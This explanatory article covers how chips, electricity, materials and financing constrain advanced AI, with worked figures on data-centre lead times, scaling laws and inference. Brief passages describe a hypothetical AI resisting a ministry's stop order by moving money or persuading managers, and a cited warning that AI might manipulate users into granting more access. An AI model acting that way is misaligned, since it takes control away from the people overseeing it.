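# Compute, energy and materials as limits on what advanced AI can bring about

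## How resources set what an AI system can do

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that run on physical machines, which need chips and electricity. The results they bring about in the world, such as a paid invoice or a new bridge, also take ordinary resources such as labour, money, steel and land. Researchers in economics, engineering and AI safety study these requirements to estimate how much a very capable AI system could change, and how fast. Even systems far beyond today's would still have such requirements. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind study of AI that would outperform large organisations of human experts. It stresses that even such a "superintelligence" would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

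### From materials to outcomes

Manufacturers make chips from silicon, copper and small amounts of many other elements. Builders use steel, copper and concrete to make power plants, transmission lines and data centres, the large halls of computers where most AI runs. Chips and electricity together supply compute, the capacity to carry out calculations. An AI model uses compute to produce plans, predictions, designs and computer code, which is thinking in a loose sense.

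*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on a family of Portuguese language models, estimates how much material one small project used. It takes the mineral composition of the NVIDIA A100 chips used for training and assigns each training run a share of that material according to how much of the chips' working life the run took up. The estimate is a lower bound because it counts only the material in the finished chips and excludes what is lost in mining and manufacturing.

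An AI system's thinking affects the world outside the computer only through people who act on its output, money, networks that connect it to other software, or machines such as robots and laboratory instruments. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps, by adding software that connects a model to a memory, a web browser and other tools. It reports that some agents already make purchases online. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) calls these channels "affordances". A system capable of corresponding by email, for example, cannot do so without access to an email account. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a model does not need a robot body to have influence, because people and software can act on the text it produces.

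Dependence in this chain also runs in both directions. Chip factories use electricity, power stations rely on chips, and AI systems already help engineers design hardware.

### Measuring compute and energy

The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP measure an amount of calculation and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure its speed, just as litres measure an amount of water and litres per second measure its flow. For energy, the joule is a unit of amount and the watt is a rate of one joule per second. Electricity statistics often use watt-hours, which also measure an amount of energy. The world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, which is an average of about 47 gigawatts over the 8,760 hours in a year.

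Economists make a related distinction between stocks and flows. A stock is the amount that exists at a given moment, such as the chips now installed in data centres. A flow is the amount that arrives or leaves per unit of time, such as the chips factories ship each month. An export ban cuts off a buyer's flow of new chips, but the buyer can keep using the chips it already has.

Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, ties energy to compute with one formula:

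C = f × P × η

Here P is the total power available in watts, f is the fraction of it that goes to computing, and η (eta) is the hardware's efficiency in operations per joule. The product C is in operations per second. Efficiency depends heavily on the numerical precision required. El Capitan, a US government supercomputer for scientific work, performs about 59 billion high-precision operations per joule, while NVIDIA's 2026 AI chip reaches a peak of about 25 trillion operations per joule at very low precision. Real workloads fall short of such peaks because chips wait for data and cooling also uses electricity. Sharma therefore uses one trillion (10^12) operations per joule as a working figure for AI.

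At an efficiency of 10^12 FLOP per joule, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 10^14 joules, or about 28 gigawatt-hours. Spread over 100 days, the run draws a steady 12 megawatts. Finishing it in ten days would take ten times the power and ten times as many chips, but the same total energy. A developer who can afford the energy may therefore still have to wait for a large enough grid connection.

Sharma concludes that today's energy supply could support far more machine thinking than humanity uses. Data centres of every kind used about 0.24% of the world's primary energy in 2024, which supports this conclusion. But the formula applies only if there are enough chips to use the power. Actual compute is the smaller of what the installed chips can perform and what the available electricity can run, so spare energy does not help a developer who has run out of chips.

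### What compute is for

Training compute is used to make a model. A program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, in response to examples. The longest stage of training takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. Inference compute is used to run the finished model each time it answers a question or takes a step in a task. Developers can substitute one for the other to some extent, and MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, cite estimates that the best split between training and inference is roughly even. They also explain that a developer with extra compute can run more copies of a model, run fewer but smarter ones, or let each copy reason for longer.

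Experiment compute is what researchers use to find out whether an idea works, for instance by training small models with and without a proposed change. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) draws on an estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of spending on AI research, with labour making up the rest. An AI system that does research needs compute both to reason and to run experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) includes a small trial of whether more reasoning can replace some of the experiments, in which the model Opus 5.0 had to keep reasoning between experiments instead of sitting idle. Its compute efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, while total cost rose by 53%. The 95% confidence interval for the efficiency factor ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

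### Growth rates and doubling times

Compute grows so fast that its growth rate matters as much as its level. If a quantity grows at a constant continuous rate g per year, then after t years it stands at e^(gt) times its starting value. Set that multiple equal to 2, solve for t, and the doubling time is

T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g

The growth rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. An economy that expands by 3% a year has g = ln 1.03, or about 0.03, and doubles in roughly 23 years. Something that grows tenfold a year has g = ln 10, or about 2.3, and doubles in 3.6 months.

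Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it, grows tenfold a year. An algorithm that reaches the same result with a third of the calculations has the same effect as tripling the hardware. The tenfold estimate combines three yearly trends. Compute per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5, investment in hardware by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by about three. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten.

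The yearly growth factors for hardware, investment and software multiply together, so their logarithms, the continuous growth rates, add. These rates are 0.41 a year for hardware, 0.92 for investment and 1.10 for software. If investment levelled off, the other two would still add up to 1.5, which means doubling every five and a half months.

The software term is the least certain. One estimate used in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* is that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, has halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of four to 25 months. That interval corresponds to efficiency growing by a factor of between about 1.4 and 8 each year. Forecasts that compound such a rate over a decade carry all of this uncertainty.

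### Three ways a resource can hold back a project

Suppose a health ministry asks an AI system to design a vaccine against a new virus and to have ten billion doses made. If the design calls for 30 micrograms of active ingredient per dose, the doses will contain 300 kilograms of it in total, and nobody can make that much from 200 kilograms of atoms. This is a hard limit, meaning one that physics or mathematics sets and no technology can pass. The AI system might find a design that works at ten micrograms, which would lower the requirement to 100 kilograms, but any given design still requires a minimum amount of material. A few hundred kilograms is a small order for the world's chemical industry, so other constraints will hold up the project long before a shortage of atoms does.

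An AI system will probably be limited by a bottleneck, the scarcest input at the time. If drug plants can make enough vaccine ingredient for 500 million doses a month but filling lines can put only 200 million doses a month into vials, output is 200 million. More compute or a better drug plant would not raise it. Doubling the filling lines would double output to 400 million, but doubling them again would raise it only to 500 million, because the drug plants would then be the bottleneck. Money, time and ingenuity can relax such a constraint, and an AI system could help by working out how to convert other factories or by designing a vaccine that needs no vials. How long this takes then matters more than whether it is possible.

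Now suppose that the filling lines exist and stand idle, but the company that owns them will not lease them, or the regulator has not approved the vaccine, or the government where the plants stand has forbidden exports. Nothing physical is missing, but someone else controls the resource, and the constraint lasts as long as that person or institution refuses. It can end in an afternoon if they sign an agreement, but it may also last for decades, however much engineering is done. The ways past it are payment, persuasion, law, theft and force, which differ in kind from the ways past a physical shortage.

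Constraints do not always fit a single category. Genewein and colleagues count real time among the fundamental limits on any AI, because a trial must wait for human bodies to respond, but they include only experiments that nobody can simulate precisely enough. If simulation could one day replace a twelve-month trial, the wait is a bottleneck rather than a fundamental limit. Scarcity and control also overlap. In 2025, according to supply-chain figures in *Measured from the feed* (2026), a paper on AI-generated video, four chip designers used about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of its capacity for advanced packaging (the step that joins processors and memory into one unit), but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies. Memory and packaging were the likely bottleneck for the industry as a whole. A fifth company seeking those parts faced both the shortage and its rivals' orders.

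### Capability and power

An AI model that can design a vaccine can only describe it to users if the model is confined to a chat window. With a budget, accounts with suppliers and authority to place orders with factories, the same model with the same weights could get the vaccine made. Its capability, meaning what it can do when it has the resources and permissions it needs, is identical in both settings, but its effects are very different.

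Power is the ability to bring about outcomes, including against the wishes of others. In the vaccine case, the system's power would be tested if the ministry changed its mind halfway through production and ordered a stop. The system would have power of its own if it could keep the factories running anyway, by moving money or persuading the managers to ignore the order. If the factories stopped, the power would lie with the ministry, however good the design was.

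Sienicki and Sienicki write "effective power" as a function of cognitive capability, autonomy, access to resources, delegated authority, coordination with other actors, and the institutions and controls that surround the system. They do not specify the form of the function, so it yields no numbers, and they do not claim that every factor is necessary. The function does allow for a case that people tend to overlook when they discuss superintelligence, in which a fairly limited system can have large effects because an organisation has placed it at a critical point.

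People disagree about how much power intelligence brings. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *the mistake of conflating intelligence*, argues that power comes mostly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to collaborate. Heads of government are seldom the best abstract reasoners in their countries, and Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty. Readers objected in the comments that this shows only that power also requires other traits, and that a single AI is already something of a collective, because it can copy itself and share its memories. The steam engine example doesn't seem to me to answer the objection about copies, because Trevithick was one man and his fate is little evidence of what would happen with a million coordinated copies of an engineer. Each copy needs compute, though, so any power gained by copying still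 depends on who owns the chips.

A system can also use its capabilities to gain power. *The Loss of Control Playbook* warns that a future system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more access. A sufficiently persuasive system could therefore loosen constraints that depend on other people's consent, but persuasion would not relieve a shortage of filling lines.

Resource limits raise three questions. The first is what resources permit an AI system to do, both under present shortages and at the limits set by physics. The second is whether AI systems would themselves try to gain resources, since chips, energy and money are useful for almost any goal. The third is who gains from controlling those resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat a takeover by AI and a takeover by the people who control it as separate dangers. Even if both were avoided, people would still have to decide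 who gets the newly valuable resources beyond Earth.

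## What limits the supply of chips, electricity and money

Data centres use less than 2% of the world's electricity, yet the companies that build them struggle to get enough of it. The most widely used figures come from the intergovernmental International Energy Agency (IEA). Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) puts data-centre consumption at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, up 17% in a year. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, projects roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 in its Stated Policies Scenario, which follows policies that governments have adopted or put forward. World electricity use is expected to grow by about 1,100 terawatt-hours every year, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, so data centres would account for slightly less than a tenth of the growth.

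AI data centers' demand for power is unusually concentrated. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports the Outlook's count of 93 large "AI factories", with a combined capacity of around 50 gigawatts, about as much as Great Britain draws at its peak.

Analysts count installed AI compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the performance of one NVIDIA H100 chip, about 10^15 FLOP/s. *Largest AI Data Center*, a dataset from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the world had 20.2 million of these units at the end of March 2026, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s at peak. At 30% of that peak, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in under five hours. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025, while electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by only 50%, according to the IEA. Newer chips do more operations per joule, and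 chips that arrived late in the year had little time to use electricity.

Spending is rising quickly too, though more slowly than the stock of compute. Capital expenditure by five technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise another 75% in 2026, to at least $700 billion. For comparison, the IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026) puts total global investment in energy at $3.4 trillion.

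### One data centre from order to operation

In Abilene, Texas, a joint venture is building Stargate, a computing campus for OpenAI. According to *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026), it should draw 1.2 gigawatts at full load and cost well over $40 billion. A developer who ordered a similar campus today would wait for several items at the same time, and the campus would open when the slowest one arrived.

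The processors come from a fab, or chip factory, where lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes these machines. If existing fabs have spare capacity, this step doesn't delay the developer. If they are full, the chip maker must order more equipment. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that this equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive and about two years to bring into full production.

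Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. A shortage of this memory developed over the winter of 2025–26, and the IEA expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article on the agency's findings, gives a lead time of one to two years for high-end memory. The processor and its memory then go through advanced packaging. A few chip designers take most of the supply of both memory and packaging, and newcomers wait behind them.

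A large data centre typically takes one to two years to build, according to Epoch AI, but the range is wide. xAI finished Colossus, a cluster of over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. It avoided much of the usual wait by using an empty appliance factory and mobile gas turbines. Meta's Hyperion campus, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four to five years.

Data centres need transformers to lower the grid's high voltage to a level their equipment can use. *The IEA Weighs in* puts the wait for a transformer at two to three years. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) puts it at two to four years, up from six to twelve months in the past, and at up to five years for the largest transformers. A data centre takes two to three years to build, according to O'Sullivan, and a new high-voltage line or substation takes about twice as long.

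On these figures, the memory arrives within two years, the building and transformers are ready after about three, and the power line comes after four to six, so halving the wait for memory would not bring the opening forward. The developer could try to avoid the line by generating electricity on site, but a new gas turbine takes five years to arrive, and orders for turbines rose by 70% in 2025. The faster projects mostly rely on something ordered or built earlier, such as a reserved turbine or a disused factory with a grid connection.

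Permitting can delay the start of construction by years. Epoch AI notes that federal environmental reviews in the United States took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, although it expects faster reviews under current politics. The IEA reports that applications are straining planning systems and that more communities now oppose nearby projects.

### How waits grow with the size of the investment

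In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long an AI laboratory would wait for compute at different levels of investment:

| Main constraint | Laboratory's investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
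| Significantly upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From top to bottom, investment rises by a factor of about 10,000 and the wait by four to five years, so each factor of ten adds about a year. Epoch AI applied this rule to OpenAI, which then had over $15 billion worth of compute and was expanding it by a factor of 2.2 a year. At that pace, OpenAI would own a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer waits would delay this until about 2035. The rule is rough, and near the end Epoch AI's article instead uses a baseline of eight months per factor of ten, which would shorten the delay.

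Several of these waits had grown by 2026. The table lists half a year for buying chips, but high-end memory alone now takes one to two years to get. It lists two to three years for a power plant, but a gas turbine takes five. The table does not include electrical transformers.

Growth in total compute has nevertheless not slowed as predicted. The world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI finds that 2.7 times as much compute was installed that year as in 2024, and that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of those years. The capacity of the largest AI data centre has been doubling every seven months. Growth has held up partly because long waits delay it without lowering it if buyers order far enough ahead.

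Epoch AI's forecast also assumed that investors would scale up in steps, waiting to see what each step earned before paying for the next. In that case, longer lead times would delay every decision. A 75% increase in spending in one year suggests that the largest companies are not waiting for clear returns. If they become more cautious, they could still start waiting between steps, and for longer than Epoch AI assumed.

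In *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), the IEA kept its central projection for 2030 close to the one it made in 2025, despite the investment boom, because bottlenecks limit the supply of energy and technology. The agency sees room for faster growth after 2030, as new factories for chips and electrical equipment come into use.

### Why spare generation does not reach the site

Suppose a region's power stations can supply 10 gigawatts, and its customers draw 6 gigawatts on average and 9.5 on the hottest afternoon of the year. On average, 4 gigawatts of capacity are idle, far more than a 1.2-gigawatt data-center campus needs. But on that afternoon the campus would raise demand to 10.7 gigawatts, 0.7 more than the power stations can supply.

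The power lines and substation that serve the campus also limit how much electricity it can receive, because they overheat if they carry too much current. Grid operators leave some capacity unused so that the rest of the network can cope when one line fails. A region may therefore have plenty of electricity when demand is low and still be unable to deliver it to a particular site.

Before connecting anything large, a grid operator has to study how it would change power flows across the network and who should pay for upgrades. These studies have a long backlog. Gillett reports that the median American power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months by 2023. A data centre that depends on a new plant has to wait for the plant's connection as well as its own.

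Worldwide, projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts are waiting to connect to the grid, according to *IEA 2026 electricity report*, a summary by the International Institute of Refrigeration. That total includes power plants and storage as well as data centres, and many of the projects will never be built. In Britain, the Institution of Engineering and Technology reports that 140 proposed data centres could need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's current peak demand. Grid operators cannot tell in advance which of the 140 proposals are serious, and building a network large enough for all of them would waste money if most were dropped. Even completed data centres are hard to plan for, because their owners fill them gradually and often ask for more capacity than they need at first.

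Investment has also grown faster in electricity generation than in grids. Japan Beyond Coal's *Global Energy is Shifting*, a summary of the IEA's 2025 outlook, reports that yearly investment in generation has risen by almost 70% since 2015, to $1 trillion, and that delays to grids and storage have become a serious bottleneck.

Flexible connections could shorten the queue. In the imaginary region, the campus could connect without any new power station if it agreed to cut its draw by 0.7 gigawatts on the hottest afternoon, by using batteries or postponing some computation. Gillett criticises American grid rules for processing applications in order of arrival and giving little credit for such flexibility. The batteries could also smooth the load of an AI data centre, which can swing by more than half the centre's rated capacity within a second. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts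 of batteries by 2030.

Many American developers plan to burn gas on site instead. *The IEA Weighs in* counts 70 gigawatts of proposed onsite capacity, of which only 5.6 gigawatts is under construction. A site without a grid connection needs spare generators for breakdowns and maintenance, and the IEA estimates that it must therefore install 30% to 70% more capacity than its demand. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of onsite gas to power data centres by 2030. The Outlook forecasts 120 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity by then, according to O'Sullivan, so most new sites will still need the grid.

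### Materials

Material shortages arise far more often because only a few plants can refine a material than because the Earth's crust holds too little worth mining. China is the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals covered in the IEA's 2025 outlook, according to Energymagz. A government in that position can restrict exports, and even without restrictions, an accident at a few plants would interrupt supply.

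Gallium is an example of concentrated refining. Manufacturers use it in power electronics, the components that convert electricity from one voltage or form to another. It occurs in small amounts in bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and refiners recover it as a by-product. The world's bauxite contains more than a million tonnes of gallium, but yearly production is below a thousand tonnes. Nearly all of that production comes from China, because few alumina refineries elsewhere have the equipment to extract gallium. Building that equipment takes years and requires a buyer willing to pay more than the Chinese price.

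Rare earths are also fairly common in the crust, and cerium is about as abundant as copper. But they are so alike chemically that a refinery must pass them through hundreds of extraction stages to separate them. Data centres use rare earths in the magnets of hard drives and cooling fans. Yttrium, usually grouped with the rare earths, is used in coatings that protect gas turbine blades from heat, so a shortage can delay electricity supply as well.

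Silicon is the second most abundant element in the Earth's crust, but chip makers grow their silicon crystals from melts held in crucibles of extremely pure quartz. Most of the best natural quartz for this comes from around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped the mines there in September 2024. They restarted within weeks, and stocks further along the supply chain prevented a chip shortage. A longer closure would have forced manufacturers to use synthetic quartz, which costs more.

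Helium, which chip factories use to cool wafers, comes closer to being geologically scarce. It forms underground over millions of years as uranium and thorium decay, and companies collect it from natural gas. Any helium that escapes into the air eventually leaks into space. Large reserves are hard to keep because liquid helium boils off within weeks. The United States and Qatar produce most of the supply, so an interruption to Qatari gas exports quickly becomes a problem for chip factories. They can recycle much of the helium they use, though recycling costs money.

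Copper is different because data centres need so much of it. The copper industry often quotes a figure of 27 tonnes per megawatt, from a Microsoft data centre in Chicago. At that rate, 120 gigawatts of new capacity would need 3.2 million tonnes, or about 650,000 tonnes a year over five years. Mines produce around 23 million tonnes a year, so data centres would use just under 3% of that, before counting the extra power lines. There is enough copper in the ground to meet this demand. But O'Sullivan reports that copper is already in short supply, and a new mine often takes more than fifteen years from discovery to production, so higher prices bring little new metal this decade and mainly push other buyers towards aluminium.

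### Which input is the bottleneck now

Many people in the industry say electricity is the bottleneck. Gillett calls its availability the primary bottleneck, meaning connections rather than total generation, and quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Meta would build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. Morales also says the bottleneck is power grids rather than chips. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company risked having chips in stock that it could not plug in.

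The argument that chips are a tighter limit than electricity starts with their relative costs. A 1.2-gigawatt campus running at full load uses about 10.5 terawatt-hours a year, which costs about $740 million at an ordinary industrial price of $70 per megawatt-hour. If the campus's chips cost $40 billion and last five years, they lose about $670 million of value every month, so a month's delay costs nearly as much as a year of electricity. A developer can therefore afford to pay double for electricity that arrives sooner, and can outbid almost any other industry for a turbine or a site. Paying more for memory doesn't get the industry as a whole more of it, because the buyers are bidding against one another for a fixed output.

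That argument has a limit, because money cannot produce electrical transformers quickly either. *The IEA Weighs in* reports that manufacturers of electrical equipment have been cautious about building new factories, and it predicts modest expansion at existing plants. A firm that built a factory to meet a boom in demand would still owe the debt if the orders disappeared.

Unused stock would be better evidence than executives' remarks, which may also be meant to influence grid policy. Chips would pile up in warehouses if electricity were the worldwide bottleneck, while data halls with working power connections would stand empty if chips were. Nadella described chips piling up at one company, but a tripling of installed compute in a year is hard to reconcile with large piles of unused chips everywhere. Most likely, memory and packaging limit how many AI chips the world gets until about the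 end of 2027, and grid connections determine where those chips go and which companies can use them first. A developer in a crowded part of the American grid may therefore be short of electricity while the world is short of memory. If memory makers expand on schedule, electricity could become the tighter limit worldwide before the end of the decade.

### Borrowing

Even the largest technology companies can no longer pay for all this from their own funds, according to the IEA, so the pace of construction now depends partly on lenders. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. That is about two fifths of the capital expenditure the IEA expects from the five big spenders.

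In its November 2026 Financial Stability Report, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chip maker's products. The sales are real, but they are weak evidence that anyone outside the circle will pay enough for AI to cover the cost. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses both a customer and an investment. Opaque financing makes it hard for lenders to see who else would lose money. The Bank also warned that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expect.

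Debt makes physical delays riskier. If a developer borrows $40 billion at 5% to buy chips and then waits a year for a grid connection, it pays $2 billion in interest, and the chips lose a fifth of their working life before they generate any revenue. Developers try to avoid this by taking delivery of the chips last, but memory makers want firm orders a year or two ahead, and a power line can be delayed by longer than that.

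A shortage of money can also arrive much faster than a shortage of equipment. Lenders can change their minds in a week, and new orders would then stop. A credit crisis would therefore slow the growth of compute, but most existing chips would keep running, possibly under new owners who had bought them cheaply. Some bottlenecks might even ease, because cancelled projects would free places in the queues for turbines and grid connections.

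### Data centres in orbit

A few companies propose to avoid the grid by putting AI chips on satellites. In an orbit that follows the line between day and night, solar panels receive almost constant sunlight. In a 2025 design study, Project Suncatcher, Google estimated that a panel there could produce up to eight times as much energy in a year as one on the ground. It proposed clusters of satellites that fly close together and exchange data by laser. SpaceX applied to American regulators in early 2026 to launch up to a million satellites for computing.

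The main cost to bring down is launch. If L is the launch price per kilogram, m the satellite's mass per kilowatt of power and T its lifetime in years, then the launch cost of one kilowatt for one year is

cost = L × m / T

A satellite like the ones SpaceX uses for internet service weighs about 20 kilograms per kilowatt. With a five-year life and a launch price of $3,600 per kilogram, launching it costs $14,400 per kilowatt-year. A kilowatt-year of electricity on the ground costs $613 at $70 per megawatt-hour. Launch prices would have to fall to about $150 per kilogram for the two to match, and that excludes the cost of the satellite itself. According to Google's study, launch prices could reach $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s if they keep falling as launches increase.

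Chips in orbit can be cooled by radiating their heat into space, although a vacuum carries none away. A flat panel at 27°C radiates about 830 watts per square metre from its two sides together, so a gigawatt of computing would need about 1.2 square kilometres of radiator, compared with about 3 square kilometres of solar panels. Cooling therefore adds mass and expense but does not make computing in orbit impossible. Radiation in space could also damage the chips. When Google exposed its AI chips to a proton beam, the high-bandwidth memory was the most sensitive part, although it showed irregularities only after nearly three times the dose expected over five years. Failed chips, which technicians routinely replace on the ground, would also be hard to replace in orbit.

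Putting data centers in orbit would save little money even if launches became cheap, because electricity is a small part of what AI computing costs and the chips cost at least as much in space. The main advantage would be avoiding the wait for a grid connection, but it would not relieve the shortage of memory. Orbital computing would also need a very large number of launches to matter. At 20 kilograms per kilowatt, one gigawatt of capacity would weigh 20,000 tonnes, or 200 launches of a rocket that carries 100 tonnes. Matching the 120 gigawatts of new capacity that the IEA expects on the ground by 2030 would take 24,000 launches.

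## How computation turns into capability

A developer with more compute can train a larger model, let a trained model work longer on each problem, or run more copies of it at once. Training uses compute once and improves every later answer, while longer reasoning and extra copies use more compute for each new problem.

### Larger training runs

A language model learns by predicting the next token, meaning a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. Its average error is the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates the loss to the size of the run. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022 and used it to design a model called Chinchilla:

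L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training text. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations.

Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, which took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Training a model with ten times as many weights on ten times as much text would take 100 times the compute and lower the loss to about 1.81. The probability the model typically gives the right token would rise from 14% to 16%. More compute cannot bring the loss below E, the 1.69 in the sum, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. If the developer always splits compute between weights and text in the best way, the part of the loss above E shrinks as C^(−0.15),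 so each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of that part.

Developers can use such a law to forecast the loss of a large training run from a series of smaller ones, but not what the finished model will be able to do. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a model could become much better at finding errors in proofs while its loss barely changed. The law also holds only for one set of algorithms and one kind of data, and it leaves out post-training, the later stage in which developers train the model on tasks and feedback. Genewein and colleagues call scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range but note cases in which simple ones break down. They leave open whether capability grows in proportion to effective compute or only by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase.

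To connect compute with useful work, researchers need a measure of ability that is easier to interpret than loss. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes the most widely used one. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, and the model usually finishes several times faster than the human.

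*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. Time horizon rose roughly as training compute to the power 0.454, so ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the compute. A tiny change in loss can therefore accompany a large change in the tasks a model completes. The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it has only 30 data points, and the researchers inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks. The horizon also levels off somewhat among the largest models, though less so after they corrected for the Llama models having all trained on the same amount of text.

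### More inference per problem

Reasoning models write out long intermediate working before they answer. Their scores on mathematics and science tests tend to rise by a similar amount each time the length of the working doubles, until the scores level off. In a February 2026 article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho cites an estimate that reasoning raised early reasoning models' scores on two such tests as much as ten times the training compute would have. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes the gain on some benchmarks as equal to that from the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

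A model can also simply try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one correct answer, and 1,000 attempts make one nearly certain. But someone or something has to recognise the correct answer among the failures. This is easy when the answer is a computer program that can be checked with a good set of tests, but hard when it is a business strategy.

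Attempts by one model also tend to fail for the same reasons. METR reports that a version of GPT-5 with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying clearly helps with the mixed group. It may also help with some of the failures, since METR normally makes only six attempts per task, and a model with a 10% chance per attempt would fail all six more than half the time. But if the model lacks an idea that the task requires, its chance of success may be so close to zero that no realistic number of attempts would help.

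### More copies at once

A server with eight AI chips performs about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s at low precision and draws about 12 kilowatts. A gigawatt would run about 83,000 of these servers, which together perform 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, given the right software. By that estimate, a gigawatt would run the equivalent of 2.5 million brains, or two million if cooling took a fifth of the electricity.

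This number could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Carlsmith considered anything from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, which gives from 250 million down to 25,000 brains per gigawatt. He also put the chance that a brain needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s at just under 10%, in which case a gigawatt would support fewer than three. The 30 petaFLOP/s is a peak that real workloads do not reach. Hardware will also change the count, since each brain-equivalent in this example uses 400 watts, compared with about 20 for a human brain, and the physical limits are far lower still.

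The most important condition is "given the right software". Carlsmith's figure is roughly the speed of one H100 chip, so by that estimate the world's 20 million H100-equivalents already had the processing capacity of 20 million brains in March 2026, but they did not do the work of 20 million additional scientists.

The number of AI copies that a data center can run can also be estimated from the operations a language model needs, without a comparison to brains. Producing one token takes about two operations for each weight in use. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, a gigawatt of servers running at a tenth of peak speed could produce 1.25 billion tokens a second. That is enough for 25 million copies, each writing 50 tokens a second, which is faster than anyone can type. The same servers could run only a tenth as many copies of a model ten times larger, so a developer who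 spends more on training a larger model can end up with fewer copies.

Extra copies of an AI help most with work that splits into independent parts. For this reason, METR does not count solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people or 1,000 copies could do it in an hour. Its typical long task is more like fixing a complicated program, where each repair reveals the next problem. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argued that even millions of automated researchers might make only limited progress, because someone has to divide their work, coordinate it and put the results back together.

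### What one proof took

In September 2026 OpenAI combined a larger training run, long reasoning and thousands of copies of a model to work on one mathematical problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. In the proof, a fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force acts on it, and its speed grows without limit within a finite time.

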